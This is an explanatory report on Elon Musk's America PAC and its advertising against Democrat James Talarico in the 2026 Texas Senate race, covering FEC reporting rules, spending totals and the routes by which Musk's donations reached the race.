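# America PAC's advertising against James Talarico in the 2026 Texas Senate race

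## The race, the super PAC and the rules on outside spending

America PAC is a political spending group that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in 2024 to help elect Donald Trump. In the autumn of 2026 it paid for an advertising campaign against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas. By October it had reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects campaign finance reports, that it had spent more than $9.4 million to oppose Talarico and about $1.8 million to support Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent. Talarico won the election on November 3.

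Talarico was the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, and the first to win any statewide election since 1994. Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024, as Cobler noted in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026). The result alone can't establish that Musk wasted his money, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads. A fuller assessment requires spending reports, donor lists, archives of the ads, votes in the Texas legislature and experiments on other campaigns. Most of that material is hard to understand without some knowledge of the race and of the law on outside money.

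### The candidates

Talarico, who was 37, represented an Austin-area district in the Texas House. He had taught in a public school and trained at a Presbyterian seminary, and he campaigned on affordability, public education and the political influence of wealthy donors. He beat US Representative Jasmine Crockett in the Democratic primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he came out of the primary with weak support among Black Texans, and that several Black politicians who had backed Crockett then urged their voters to support him.

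Paxton, the state's third-term attorney general, was a close ally of Trump, who endorsed him. He won the nomination in a May 2026 runoff, beating the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, by nearly 28 points. Cornyn's side had spent roughly $100 million on advertising attacking Paxton. This was before America PAC spent anything in Texas, and the result alone doesn't show what effect the ads had.

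Paxton's record gave Cornyn plenty of material for his ads. In May 2023 the Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton on charges of corruption and abuse of office, but the state Senate, which tries impeachments, acquitted him. Democrats continued to raise the subject. The director of Lone Star Rising, a group supporting Talarico, said the trial cost taxpayers $5.1 million and that they paid another $6.6 million to former senior aides who had reported Paxton to the FBI and said he unlawfully fired them for it. Republican leaders had warned during the primary that nominating Paxton could lose them the seat.

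The attacks on Talarico also began early. The day after the runoff, Paxton released an ad built from old clips, whose settings The Texas Tribune identified. Talarico had said "God is nonbinary" in a House debate on school sports teams. In a committee debate on a similar bill, he had said there were six biological sexes, referring to people with chromosomal variations. In 2022, he had called his re-election bid a "non-meat" campaign. Trump called him a vegan, which he is not. Talarico answered that he regretted some of his statements and that Paxton was clipping his "cringey comments" to distract from corruption. When America PAC entered the race about three months later, Texans had already heard Talarico portrayed as a radical.

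The race drew national money because the seat mattered to both parties' hopes of a Senate majority. The majority party decides which bills and nominations reach a vote, and Republicans were defending their majority in a year when Trump's approval was low. *Republicans fret as Talarico bombards airwaves and Paxton awaits Trump team's cash* (Raju, Svitek and Wright, 2026) reported at the end of August that Texas could decide control of the chamber and that Republicans were alarmed by the Democratic advantage in ad spending. The gap began with the candidates' own fundraising. Talarico had raised $72 million and Paxton $16.8 million, according to *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026). To close the gap, Republicans would need outside groups to supply most of the money.

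### What a super PAC may do

An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, collects contributions within legal limits and can give money to candidates. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not cap contributions to groups that make only "independent expenditures". The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* and USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* both describe this history.

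The FEC's guide *Making independent expenditures* explains the two conditions an independent expenditure must meet. The message must expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, and the spender must not have made it in cooperation with, or at the request of, a candidate or a party. "Vote against Talarico" would plainly meet the first condition. An ad without such words also meets it if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate, whatever its maker intended.

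The second condition follows from the purpose of contribution limits, which is to stop donors from buying a politician's gratitude. Courts have treated spending that a candidate is not involved in as less of a danger. If Paxton's campaign could tell Musk's group what to say and when to say it, the ads would be worth as much to Paxton as a cheque. The law therefore counts a coordinated ad as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make to a candidate.

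To decide whether an ad is coordinated, the FEC looks at who paid, what the ad contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. Attack ads like America PAC's meet the first two parts of that test almost automatically, because an outsider paid for them and they urged the defeat of a Senate candidate. The third part, conduct, does not require a formal agreement. It is met if the campaign asks for the ad, takes a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing, or conveys its plans in a substantial discussion with the payer. A shared vendor or former campaign employee can also create coordination by passing inside information to the payer within 120 days.

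Most of these standards, however, exempt information from public sources, including a candidate's speeches, press releases and website. A super PAC can therefore build its ads around anything a campaign publishes, so similar messages from Paxton and America PAC are weak evidence of coordination. The restriction also covers only coordination with candidates and parties, so outside groups may divide up the work among themselves.

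Every independent expenditure must carry a notice that names the payer and states whether a candidate authorized it. These notices make it much easier to match an online ad to the group that paid for it.

### "Support" and "oppose"

When a committee reports an independent expenditure, it lists the vendor, amount, date, purpose and one candidate, and ticks either "Support" or "Oppose". There is no box for an ad that compares two candidates. If an ad praises one candidate and criticizes the other, or a canvasser does both in the same visit, the committee has to divide the cost somehow.

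America PAC's own filings give a good idea of how it has done this. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024), from October of that year, lists $26,929 for digital media under Nick Begich, the Republican in Alaska's House race, and the same amount to the same vendor under Mary Peltola, the Democrat. In a Colorado district, the group listed $14,315.19 for printing and postage under the Democrat, Yadira Caraveo, and $14,315.20 under the Republican, Gabe Evans. The amounts differ by a cent because they are the two halves of a bill for $28,630.39.

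In cases like these, the split between supporting and opposing is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't measure how negative the material was. In Texas, however, America PAC reported spending about five dollars against Talarico for every dollar in favour of Paxton, so it can't simply have cut every bill in half. Even so, the labels are the group's own description of its spending, and finding out what the ads said requires looking at them.

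### Two reporting clocks

The public learns about a political committee's spending sooner than it learns about the donors. Until the 20th day before an election, a committee must file a report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000. After that day, which was October 14 for the Texas election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, as the FEC explains in *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 3X*. The hours are counted from when the ad or leaflet reaches the public, which may be well after the group ordered it. Whoever signs the report certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent.

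The running total on these rapid reports covers the whole race, so it combines spending for Paxton with spending against Talarico. The committee must also report the same spending again in its next regular filing, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*, so adding the rapid reports to the regular filings counts it twice.

Donors appear only in the regular filings. PACs may choose to file monthly or quarterly in an election year. For those on the quarterly schedule, the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* and its *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* give these dates:

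| Money received in 2026 | Donors public by |
|---|---|
| April 1 to June 30 | July 15 |
| July 1 to September 30 | October 15 |
| October 1 to October 14 | October 22 |
| October 15 to November 23 | December 3 |

Texans could therefore follow America PAC's spending almost to election day, but a donation received on October 15 could go undisclosed until a month after the vote. A super PAC can also name a company or another group as its donor without revealing where that donor got the money. The source of America PAC's money was clearer than usual, because nearly all of it came from Musk.

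### America PAC before Texas

The group filed its founding papers on May 22, 2024, according to a complaint that Priorities USA, a hostile organization, sent to the FEC that July (*America PAC FEC Complaint*). Musk put more than $70 million into it over the summer, Fortune (2024) reported, and by the end of the campaign it had spent more than $260 million to help elect Trump. Much of its work was door-knocking, and America PAC has said it reached more than 10 million doors in more than six swing states.

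That number may be too high, because the Guardian found that paid canvassers had claimed visits they never made. Wired described canvassers who rode in the back of a rented van and faced quotas they could not meet. After the election, Fortune (2024) recounted both investigations but still judged the door-knocking to be arguably the group's most effective work, citing higher turnout for Trump in important rural areas. But higher turnout where the group was active doesn't show that the group caused it, since turnout can rise for many reasons.

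On election night Musk said that America PAC would keep going and prepare for the midterms. In 2025 he spent about four months running the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, and in May he told the Qatar Economic Forum that he would spend a lot less on politics in future. Soon afterwards he broke with Trump over the spending in the president's "big, beautiful bill" and floated the idea of a third party. America PAC's spending also fell. It spent about $50 million in 2025, but less than $3 million of that after June, none of it on independent expenditures. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it had $275,000 in cash at the end of December.

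Musk was giving to Republicans again by then, and news of America PAC's revival came out in July 2026. Axios, in *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms*, described a plan for door-knocking, digital ads and direct mail under Chris Young, Musk's chief political adviser. The aim was to turn out conservatives who often skip elections without a presidential race, so that other Republican groups could concentrate on television. In Texas, an ad attacking Talarico could raise turnout by alarming Republicans who had planned to stay at home, but it could also persuade undecided voters not to vote for him.

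The budget figure is often repeated but unconfirmed. On July 30 Reuters relayed a New York Times report that Musk had authorized between $100 million and $120 million for work in at least eight states. The Times cited two anonymous sources, and America PAC's spokesman declined to confirm any figure. Hammann's account dates the authorization, of more than $100 million, to November 2025. The public filings could not confirm the budget. America PAC began 2025 with $2.2 million, and Reuters found that it had since raised $50.3 million and spent $52.3 million, which leaves roughly $200,000. The plan therefore depended on money that Musk had not yet given or that no filing had yet disclosed.

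America PAC's first spending on any 2026 race came in August. It reported spending about $800,000 for Republican House and Senate candidates around the country, including almost $250,000 on the Texas race, more than on any other. Most of the Texas spending was dated August 20, but Hammann found that the group didn't disclose it until the first days of September. The reporting deadline is counted from when material goes out to the public, so the filing was not necessarily late. The group listed all of the spending as "printing", which usually means mailers, signs and flyers.

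## Federal spending reports: how much went against Talarico, and on what

America PAC's first reported spending on the Texas race was small and split evenly between supporting Paxton and opposing Talarico. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 entries in the group's first midterm filing, the largest of which were $123,000 each for Paxton and against Talarico. By October the group had reported about 45 times as much spending on the race and had labelled most of it as opposition to Talarico.

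### The running total

The even split seems to have lasted only one filing. Schouten and Svitek report in *Musk has started spending money to help Ken Paxton* that America PAC disclosed another $2.9 million of midterm spending on the night of Friday, September 4, nearly half of it for Texas. The next day, The Texas Tribune put the group's total against Talarico at $1.4 million. Subtracting the August spending against him leaves almost $1.3 million in new spending against him, out of at most $1.45 million in new Texas spending. If both reports are right, roughly 90% of the new Texas spending counted as opposition.

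| Reported by | Against Talarico | For Paxton | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | about $123,000 | about $123,000 | more than $247,000 |
| September 5 | $1.4 million | unclear | unclear |
| September 11 | unclear | unclear | nearly $2.4 million |
| October, exact day unclear | more than $9.4 million | about $1.8 million | about $11.2 million |

ABC57's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms* gives the combined figure for early September, and WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026) gives the one for September 11. Nearly four-fifths of the October total was therefore reported after September 11, less than eight weeks before the election.

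The October figures are the best known and the hardest to trace. They are running totals, and it is unclear what date they run through or who first added them up. Readers can check them in the FEC's database, where America PAC is committee C00879510. The PAC reports each independent expenditure on its own line of a form called Schedule E. Rebuilding the two totals would mean taking every line for the Texas Senate election, keeping only the latest version of any amended notice, and adding up the "Oppose" and "Support" lines separately.

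Guardrails Action's *Musk Money Watch*, a website hostile to Musk, takes its figures live from the same FEC notices. For each race, it displays the year-to-date total that America PAC entered on its most recent line. On the October figures, that combined total would be about $11.2 million. Treating it as the amount spent against Talarico would overstate that spending by about a fifth.

The Texas Tribune's running account of money in the race provides a loose check on the size of the October figures. On October 21, it ranked MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, as the second-largest spender on Paxton's side, with $30.4 million. America PAC's total should therefore have been lower, and $11.2 million is. Many other totals would also fit, so the ranking can't confirm the exact amounts or the split between them.

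### The missing final total

America PAC probably spent more in Texas before election day, but it is unclear how much. A late rise would fit the group's record in 2024, when the running total it reported for the presidential race grew from $55.2 million in mid-September to $152.7 million on the eve of the election. Its Texas spending may not have followed the same pattern, but an October total is not a reliable estimate of the final one.

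The larger figures published after the election cover broader spending, so they don't update the $9.4 million. The $486 million in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, is everything Musk gave to candidates and committees in the midterms. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, put his spending on the Texas race at more than $200 million, but that includes money he gave to other groups.

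Mesa's account, which put the money America PAC received at $216 million, suggests that the group had plenty left to spend. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) put Musk's contributions to it at more than $76 million in mid-October, when filings covered donations up to the end of September. If the difference is mostly money that arrived in October, America PAC could have multiplied its Texas spending in the last weeks. The donation figures don't show whether it did, so that would have to be checked in the late Schedule E notices.

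### How much of it was digital

The $9.4 million paid for printing as well as digital advertising. At least the first $123,000 or so spent against Talarico went on printing. The $1.4 million reported by September 5 was for "digital media and printing", in The Texas Tribune's words, with no breakdown between the two. The group's September attack ads ran online and on streaming platforms, as Axios' *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* (2026) reported. Those ads drew more notice than any other part of the campaign.

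How the rest breaks down by purpose is unclear. The categories may resemble those in America PAC's 2024 filings, which included "digital media", "printing/postage", "texting" and "canvassing/field operations". A full set of the Texas entries could be sorted the same way. Without that breakdown, it is fair to say that America PAC spent more than $9.4 million opposing Talarico, but it would be a guess to say that all of it went to digital ads.

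Even a complete list would leave some doubt, because "digital" has no fixed meaning in these reports. NOTUS's *Trump’s Super PAC Drops $10 Million in Texas Senate Race* described MAGA Inc.'s first purchase in the race, worth $10 million, as expenditures for digital advertising, while the Texas Tribune described it as streaming television and digital advertising. A Texan who saw one of these ads while streaming a programme on a television would probably have called it a TV ad. America PAC also used streaming, so its "digital media" lines may include ads that people watched on a television.

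A super PAC had good reasons to spend its money this way. Candidates, unlike outside groups, are entitled to discounted rates on broadcast television and radio, so a dollar from Talarico's campaign bought more airtime than a dollar from Musk. Campaigns and outside groups pay on equal terms for streaming and digital ads. Texas also has 20 media markets, and Senate Republican leader John Thune estimated that running an ad statewide cost $8 million a week on television alone. At that price, all the spending America PAC had reported against Talarico by October would have paid for a little over a week.

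One count, whose source and method are unclear, put America PAC's spending on digital ads about transgender issues at $1.3 million between September 6 and October 1, or about 14% of the $9.4 million. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the smaller one covers a single subject over less than four weeks and may leave out streaming. The rest could have gone to ads on other subjects, mailers, text messages, canvassing or anything the group bought later in October. If the count is roughly right, it would be a mistake to treat the full $9.4 million as spending on transgender ads.

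### What "84% opposing" means

In the October figures, America PAC labelled $9.4 million of its $11.2 million in spending (84%) as opposing Talarico. The share spent on purely negative material may be lower, because the group may have split some bills evenly between Talarico and his opponent, as it did with rival candidates in 2024.

Some of those halved bills were for canvassing. On the day before the 2024 election, America PAC recorded $40,000 for canvassing under Trump and $40,000 under Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent, both to the same firm. The matching August amounts for Paxton and Talarico suggest that it also split its bills when it began spending on the Texas race.

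If America PAC followed that rule, each dollar it reported for Paxton from a shared bill was matched by a dollar against Talarico. If all $1.8 million of the support for Paxton came from shared bills, about $3.6 million went on material that compared the candidates, and the remaining $7.6 million, or 68% of the total, went on material about Talarico alone. If none of the support came from shared bills, the amount spent on material about Talarico alone rises to $9.4 million, or 84%.

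The true figure could lie outside that range if America PAC divided some bills unevenly, and the group does not split every bill in half. A 2024 notice from the group lists $3,877.13 of text messages under David Valadao and $4,837.57 under Ken Calvert, both Republican congressmen from California, with no matching sums for their opponents on the page. Still, unless uneven splits were common, most of the Texas money paid for material about Talarico alone.

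Canvassing reported as "opposing" a candidate may also be intended to turn out the other side's voters. The 2024 filing classed half of a canvassing bill as spending against Harris, though the same canvassers were presumably also there to get Trump's supporters to vote. If America PAC treated its Texas canvassers the same way, some of the $9.4 million paid for conversations on Republican doorsteps rather than attack ads.

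### Next to the other groups

America PAC was a minor spender in this race. The Texas Tribune's October 21 account provides comparison figures from about the same date, though the exact day of the October figures in the America PAC row below is unclear.

| Group | Against Talarico | For Paxton | Share opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas PAC | $78.7 million | $69.6 million | 53% |
| MAGA Inc. | $22.9 million | $7.5 million | 75% |
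| America PAC | $9.4 million | $1.8 million | 84% |

Outside groups had together spent nearly $150 million against Talarico by then. America PAC accounted for about 6% of that, MAGA Inc. for about 15% and Texas PAC for a little over half. America PAC devoted a larger share of its spending to opposition than either of the larger groups did. The same caution about labels applies to all three rows.

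Texas PAC, formed in late summer, is a separate super PAC tied to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC of Senate Republicans. Caputo (2026), in *PAC spent $131 million in 17 days to rescue Paxton*, calculated that it spent more than $7.7 million a day in the second half of September. At that rate, it spent as much as America PAC's entire October total in about a day and a half. It reported $61.4 million in the last two days of that period alone.

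The two groups are easy to confuse because Musk backed both. ABC News found that Texas PAC had received $158 million from the Senate Leadership Fund in two transfers, each a day after Musk gave the fund the same amount. So a claim that Musk spent more than $150 million against Talarico can be broadly right, even though America PAC's own total is $9.4 million. However, Texas PAC reported nearly half of its spending to the FEC as support for Paxton rather than opposition to Talarico.

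By the end of October, outside spending against Talarico had jumped again. Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026* (2026), which tracks the race's ads and money, put the total at $220.9 million in its October 29 update, including $112.2 million from Texas PAC. America PAC's $9.4 million is about 4% of that total, but the $9.4 million figure is older, so the PAC's actual share would be higher if it had kept spending in the meantime.

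Outside groups spent much less to help Talarico. Semblen counted $35.6 million supporting him and $98.7 million opposing Paxton, but much of the spending against Paxton dates from the Republican primary, when Cornyn's allies were trying to defeat him. These totals exclude what the parties spent in coordination with their candidates. The Supreme Court had struck down the limits on that spending, and The Texas Tribune expected Republicans to benefit more.

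America PAC also mattered less in early September than its publicity suggested. It had reported spending $1.4 million against Talarico when The Texas Tribune put the general-election spending of Lone Star Liberty PAC, then the main pro-Paxton group, at $18.9 million. MAGA Inc. had just added its $10 million, split evenly between supporting Paxton and opposing Talarico. At about this time, Republican groups overtook Talarico's campaign in weekly ad spending, by $11 million to $4 million according to Schouten and Svitek, who named Lone Star Liberty PAC as the leader.

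### Next to the candidates

Both campaigns raised more than $11.2 million between July and September alone. Talarico raised about $64 million, a record quarter for a Senate race, and Paxton raised $18 million. By The Texas Tribune's count, Talarico had raised $136.9 million since the start of 2025 and Paxton $35.6 million. Semblen, which follows the filings up to October 14, gives $146.3 million for Talarico and $22.3 million for Paxton. Its lower figure for Paxton seems to leave out his joint fundraising committees, through which a candidate raises money with other candidates or party groups and then shares it. The Tribune traced $16.1 million of Paxton's total to those committees.

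America PAC's spending equaled about half of what Paxton's campaign committee had raised and less than 8% of what Talarico's had raised. The spending was substantial help to Paxton, but America PAC was one of several groups opposing Talarico, who had more than enough money to respond.

### Next to America PAC's other races

Texas accounted for about 31% of the spending in America PAC's August filing, which covered contests in 13 states. Hammann found that the group spent more than $170,000 on Maine and $105,000 on Ohio, while the smallest amount was $500, spent on Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey. Adding the September 4 filing raises Texas's share to around 45% of about $3.7 million.

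It is unclear whether that share held. Later attack ads targeted Democratic Senate candidates in Ohio, Iowa and Alaska as well as Talarico, and a group with $216 million could have increased its spending in every race. Reaching voters in Texas is also expensive, and Alaska has a small fraction of Texas's population, so a larger sum in Texas would not necessarily buy more advertising per voter than in Alaska.

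### Spending outside the totals

The $11.2 million covers only independent expenditures. America PAC was also paying for digital ads about voter registration, which Schouten and Svitek distinguished from its spending on candidates. In one of these ads, the group told Facebook users in Texas that their state "could flip control of the Senate" and encouraged them to check that they were registered. Such an ad can help Paxton if the group shows it mainly to likely Republicans, but it would not normally count as an independent expenditure because it doesn't ask people to vote for anyone. The totals can therefore overstate America PAC's digital attack on Talarico, because they include printing, while leaving out some of its digital advertising in Texas.

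Independent-expenditure reports can leave out much of what America PAC spends. Of the roughly $50 million it spent in 2025, only about $87,000 appears to have been independent expenditures, according to the FEC. That year was unusual, with few federal elections, and Musk's main political effort was a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a state contest.

In Texas the biggest uncertainty of this kind is the field campaign. Schouten and Svitek reported in September that America PAC was hiring for a turnout operation, which one person who had spoken to the group expected to be expansive. Mesa wrote after the election that Republicans had depended on the group to get their voters out. Talarico (2026) went further in a fundraising appeal, *Elon Musk is spending almost $200 million to buy Ken Paxton*, saying that Paxton had "functionally turned over his entire field and turnout operation" to the group.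 Talarico was Paxton's opponent, but Mesa's description also suggests heavy reliance on America PAC. The 2024 filings suggest that the group would report at least some canvassers' pay as independent expenditures. Costs such as offices, voter data and recruitment may appear only in its regular reports, which need not link them to Texas. The full cost of its work in the state could therefore be well above $11.2 million.

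A Schedule E line records what the group spent on an ad, but not the ad's script, which websites or streaming services carried it, how many people saw it, or whether the group aimed it at loyal Republicans or undecided voters.

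## Donor records: who paid for America PAC

Elon Musk gave America PAC $50.31 million between January 2025 and June 2026, or 99.98% of its donations. All other donors together gave $7,927.50. The group had only $274,171 left on June 30, according to its second-quarter report, so the ads against Talarico depended on what Musk gave from July onward. Published figures for his gifts to the group range from $76 million to $216 million, mainly because they cover different periods.

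### The donors before July 2026

A super PAC has to name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. America PAC's report for the first half of 2025 names five people besides Musk, who gave $1,689 between them. The one who gave the most, $560, listed the group's own post office box as an address. Another listed an address also used by a social media consultant whom the group later paid at least $30,000. So at least two of the five probably had ties to America PAC. The next three reports name only Musk and a company he controls.

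The totals in these reports rule out a gift to America PAC from the Elon Musk Revocable Trust. Mesa found that the trust put $10 million into the Texas race through another group, the pro-Paxton super PAC Lone Star Liberty PAC. That was more than twice the $4.3 million that Lone Star Liberty PAC had raised from all donors between April and June.

It is less certain that Musk was the only large donor in the autumn, when the group's income rose enormously. ABC News and Mesa both drew on the later filings, and neither names another large donor.

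### United States of America Inc.

About $30.2 million of the $50.31 million, or 60%, came as in-kind gifts, meaning that someone else paid for goods or services that America PAC used. United States of America Inc., a company that Musk controls, paid for them. Mesa calls the company a nonprofit, and the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, calls it a Texas corporation, but it could be both.

The filings list each of these gifts twice, once under the company and once under Musk. America PAC's year-end report, for example, has a $1,250,418 entry for "petition incentives" under each name. The report's totals include the money only once, but anyone who adds the company's gifts to Musk's will overstate his giving by about $30 million.

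In the second quarter of 2026, all of Musk's contributions came through the company. The largest was $374,983 for voter data consulting, which suggests that America PAC was preparing for the midterms while it had little cash of its own.

The arrangement also led the Campaign Legal Center to file a complaint with the FEC in April against United States of America Inc. (*CLC Alleges Musk Used Corporate Shell to Evade Federal Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The center alleges that the company processed more than $81 million in incentive payments for America PAC's 2024 campaign, and that this let Musk and the PAC avoid disclosing who received the money. It argues that the company should have registered as a political committee and filed its own reports.

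The complaint concerns the 2024 election, not the Texas ads, but America PAC kept using the company. The PAC's report for the first three months of 2026 lists another $347,996 in petition incentives from the company. These entries show that the money was Musk's, but they don't name the people who ultimately received it.

### How $76 million became $216 million

ABC News reported that Musk had put more than $76 million into America PAC, a figure that covers only July to September 2026. It is part of the $276 million he gave to all groups in those three months, a total also given in MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press report. Mesa's figure of $216 million covers the whole election cycle up to October 14, so it includes the $50 million from before July and whatever Musk gave in early October.

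The post-election report, due on December 3, adds his last gifts. Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, relays CNBC's account of it. Musk gave America PAC another $37.8 million in two payments, followed by $3.1 million in kind just after the election. These are the pieces put together:

| When Musk gave | To America PAC | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to June 2026 | $50.3 million | $50.3 million |
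| July to September 2026 | more than $76 million | about $126 million |
| October 1 to 14 | about $90 million | $216 million |
| October 15 to November 23 | $40.9 million | about $257 million |

The early October figure is the least reliable, because it comes from subtracting the earlier gifts from Mesa's total. News outlets disagreed about the amount when the filing came out on October 22. *Musk's $76 Million* (2026), a comparison of their coverage by the automated website The Stochastic Parrot, used $76 million in its headline. If that figure is right, Musk gave about $76 million twice, once over the summer and once in early October, and about $14 million of Mesa's total is unexplained. In-kind gifts might account for the gap.

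After the election, America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk, reducing his net contribution to about $237 million. The refund suggests that the group had more money than it could use by election day. If so, a shortage of funds is unlikely to have limited its advertising in Texas.

One other published figure is misleading. In early September, The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms* said America PAC had a $50 million war chest. Musk had given the group that much since the start of 2025, but it had spent nearly all of it by the end of June. It may well have had $50 million by September, but only if Musk had given that much again over the summer.

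### Musk's total for the cycle

Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to the Bloomberg report that Political Wire quoted. That seems to be Mesa's total of $445.6 million through October 14 plus the $40.9 million in the December filing. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the New York Times' count of $474 million, which was published the day before the election and drew on state as well as federal filings. Adding the same $40.9 million to that count gives the higher total of $515 million that Porter reported.

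| Total | Runs to | Apparently based on |
|---|---|---|
| $445.6 million | October 14 | federal filings |
| $474 million | before the election | federal and state filings |
| $486 million | November 23 | federal filings |
| $515 million | November 23 | federal and state filings |

The $486 million figure is the better one for federal politics, and the $515 million figure is closer to Musk's total known giving. State-level gifts probably explain much of the difference. They include $5.5 million to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, according to his opponent's campaign, and $10 million to the Republican Governors Association. None of the totals appears to subtract the $20 million refund.

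The sum is a record on any of these counts. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Tests What Nearly Half a Billion Dollars Can Buy* (2026) quotes the New York Times' finding that no donor had ever given more in one cycle, apart from candidates funding their own campaigns. The next largest donors in the midterms, Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, gave $150 million.

By October 14, Musk had given $216 million to America PAC, $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund and $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which supports House Republicans. Together, these gifts made up 93% of his total. His smaller gifts included $10 million to a super PAC backing a Senate candidate in Kentucky. NOTUS reported that he also gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. in June 2025, weeks after his public falling-out with Trump.

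### The second route into Texas

Most of the money that Musk put into the Texas race did not pass through America PAC. ABC News traced it through two other groups:

- On September 9, the first day of a Republican convention in Dallas, Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund. The fund transferred $75 million to Texas PAC the next day.
- On September 23, Musk gave the fund another $83 million. It transferred $83 million to Texas PAC the next day.

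Texas PAC received its first transfer a few weeks after it was formed. It received $158 million in transfers, about 17 times what America PAC had reported spending against Talarico by October.

Super PACs may legally pass money to one another in this way. It is reasonable to treat Musk as the source of the money, because the Senate Leadership Fund twice passed on exactly the sum he had given, within a day, and an $83 million match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The fund had other donors and could in principle have sent their money to Texas PAC while spending Musk's elsewhere. The filings don't record whether Musk asked for his money to go to Texas, so it is unclear whether he or the fund's leaders made that choice. The fund did not immediately answer ABC News' request for comment.

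The arrangement helped Senate Republicans either way, because it let them support Paxton on a large scale without taking money from their candidates in states such as North Carolina, Maine and Ohio.

Texans could follow Texas PAC's spending in its rapid reports during September, but they could not see who had funded it until the quarterly reports came due on October 15. Musk's first gift could therefore go undisclosed for 36 days and his second for 22.

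Even then, Texas PAC's report listed the Senate Leadership Fund as the donor. To see Musk's part, a voter also had to open the fund's report and match the dates and amounts. ABC News published that match on October 16. *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission* (Birenbaum and Serrano, 2026) identified him the next day, less than three weeks before the election.

The $158 million, the trust's $10 million and the $11.2 million that America PAC had reported spending on the race by October add up to about $179 million. Mesa's figure for Musk's spending in Texas is more than $200 million. America PAC's later spending and its field campaign could explain the difference.

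### Why Musk gave

America PAC's public explanations were about national politics. When the group returned in July, its spokesman, Andrew Romeo, presented it as part of a Republican effort to keep control of Congress. He told the Washington Examiner that the group was "excited to again be part of the team" (*Elon Musk PAC to 'team' up with GOP campaign apparatus*, 2026). In October, he told the New York Times that if Democrats won, "America risks becoming a socialist, woke and borderless country". He added that the money gave Republicans a fighting chance in a year when history was against them.

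Musk's own comments on Talarico focused on immigration. He formally endorsed Paxton in October and then wrote on X that Talarico favoured open borders and mass legalization as a way to create "a permanent majority to end democracy in America".

Musk also has large business interests in Texas, where he has based his companies. Talarico argued that these interests were Musk's real motive. In an interview on October 19, he accused Musk of trying to buy a state park in South Texas, and he later told voters that Musk wanted the state's land, water and tax dollars. Mesa noted that Talarico offered no evidence of a deal to trade political support for public land, and Abbott said that no vote on a sale was imminent.

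The accusation also has little bearing on the Senate race, because a US senator has no vote on selling a Texas state park. It would be more relevant to Musk's gifts to Abbott. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, sued for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between the governor's office and Musk. A judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

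Control of Congress could matter more to Musk's businesses than any one Texas seat. Porter reported after the election that Democrats had promised to investigate those businesses and Musk's ties to Trump. Musk could plausibly have spent heavily on Senate and House races in many states to avoid such scrutiny, but this is only an inference from his interests, and his stated political views would explain the same spending.

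ABC News, Mesa and Porter don't connect Musk's donations with AI policy, and Romeo's statements don't mention it. Musk does own an AI company, and on September 29, six days after his second large gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, he attended a White House meeting on AI with Trump and other technology executives. The AI industry's super PACs are separate and have other funders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future, which opposes regulations that it thinks constrain innovation, has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants AI safety rules, has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic.

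### Talarico's wealthy backers

Talarico made Musk's money part of his case to voters. "This Senate seat doesn't belong to Elon Musk," he said while campaigning, and he accused Musk of wanting "his very own personal United States senator". His critics answered that billionaires backed him too, a charge Crockett had already made during the Democratic primary.

Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting Talarico, raised just under $9 million between September 2025 and March 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it spent almost all of that on ads promoting him and attacking Crockett. The group's treasurer had taught in San Antonio through Teach for America at the same time as Talarico. This suggests that the group had personal ties to him, though it doesn't show that they coordinated.

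Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, was Lone Star Rising's largest donor. He gave $500,000 in January, $1 million in February and $10 million in the second quarter. The Texas Tribune found that the $10 million gift made up nearly 80% of the group's income that quarter. By the end of June, he had given more than half of the roughly $22 million it had raised. Mesa puts his total giving in support of Talarico at $16.5 million and cites the New York Times' view that it reflected a simmering feud between Hoffman and Musk.

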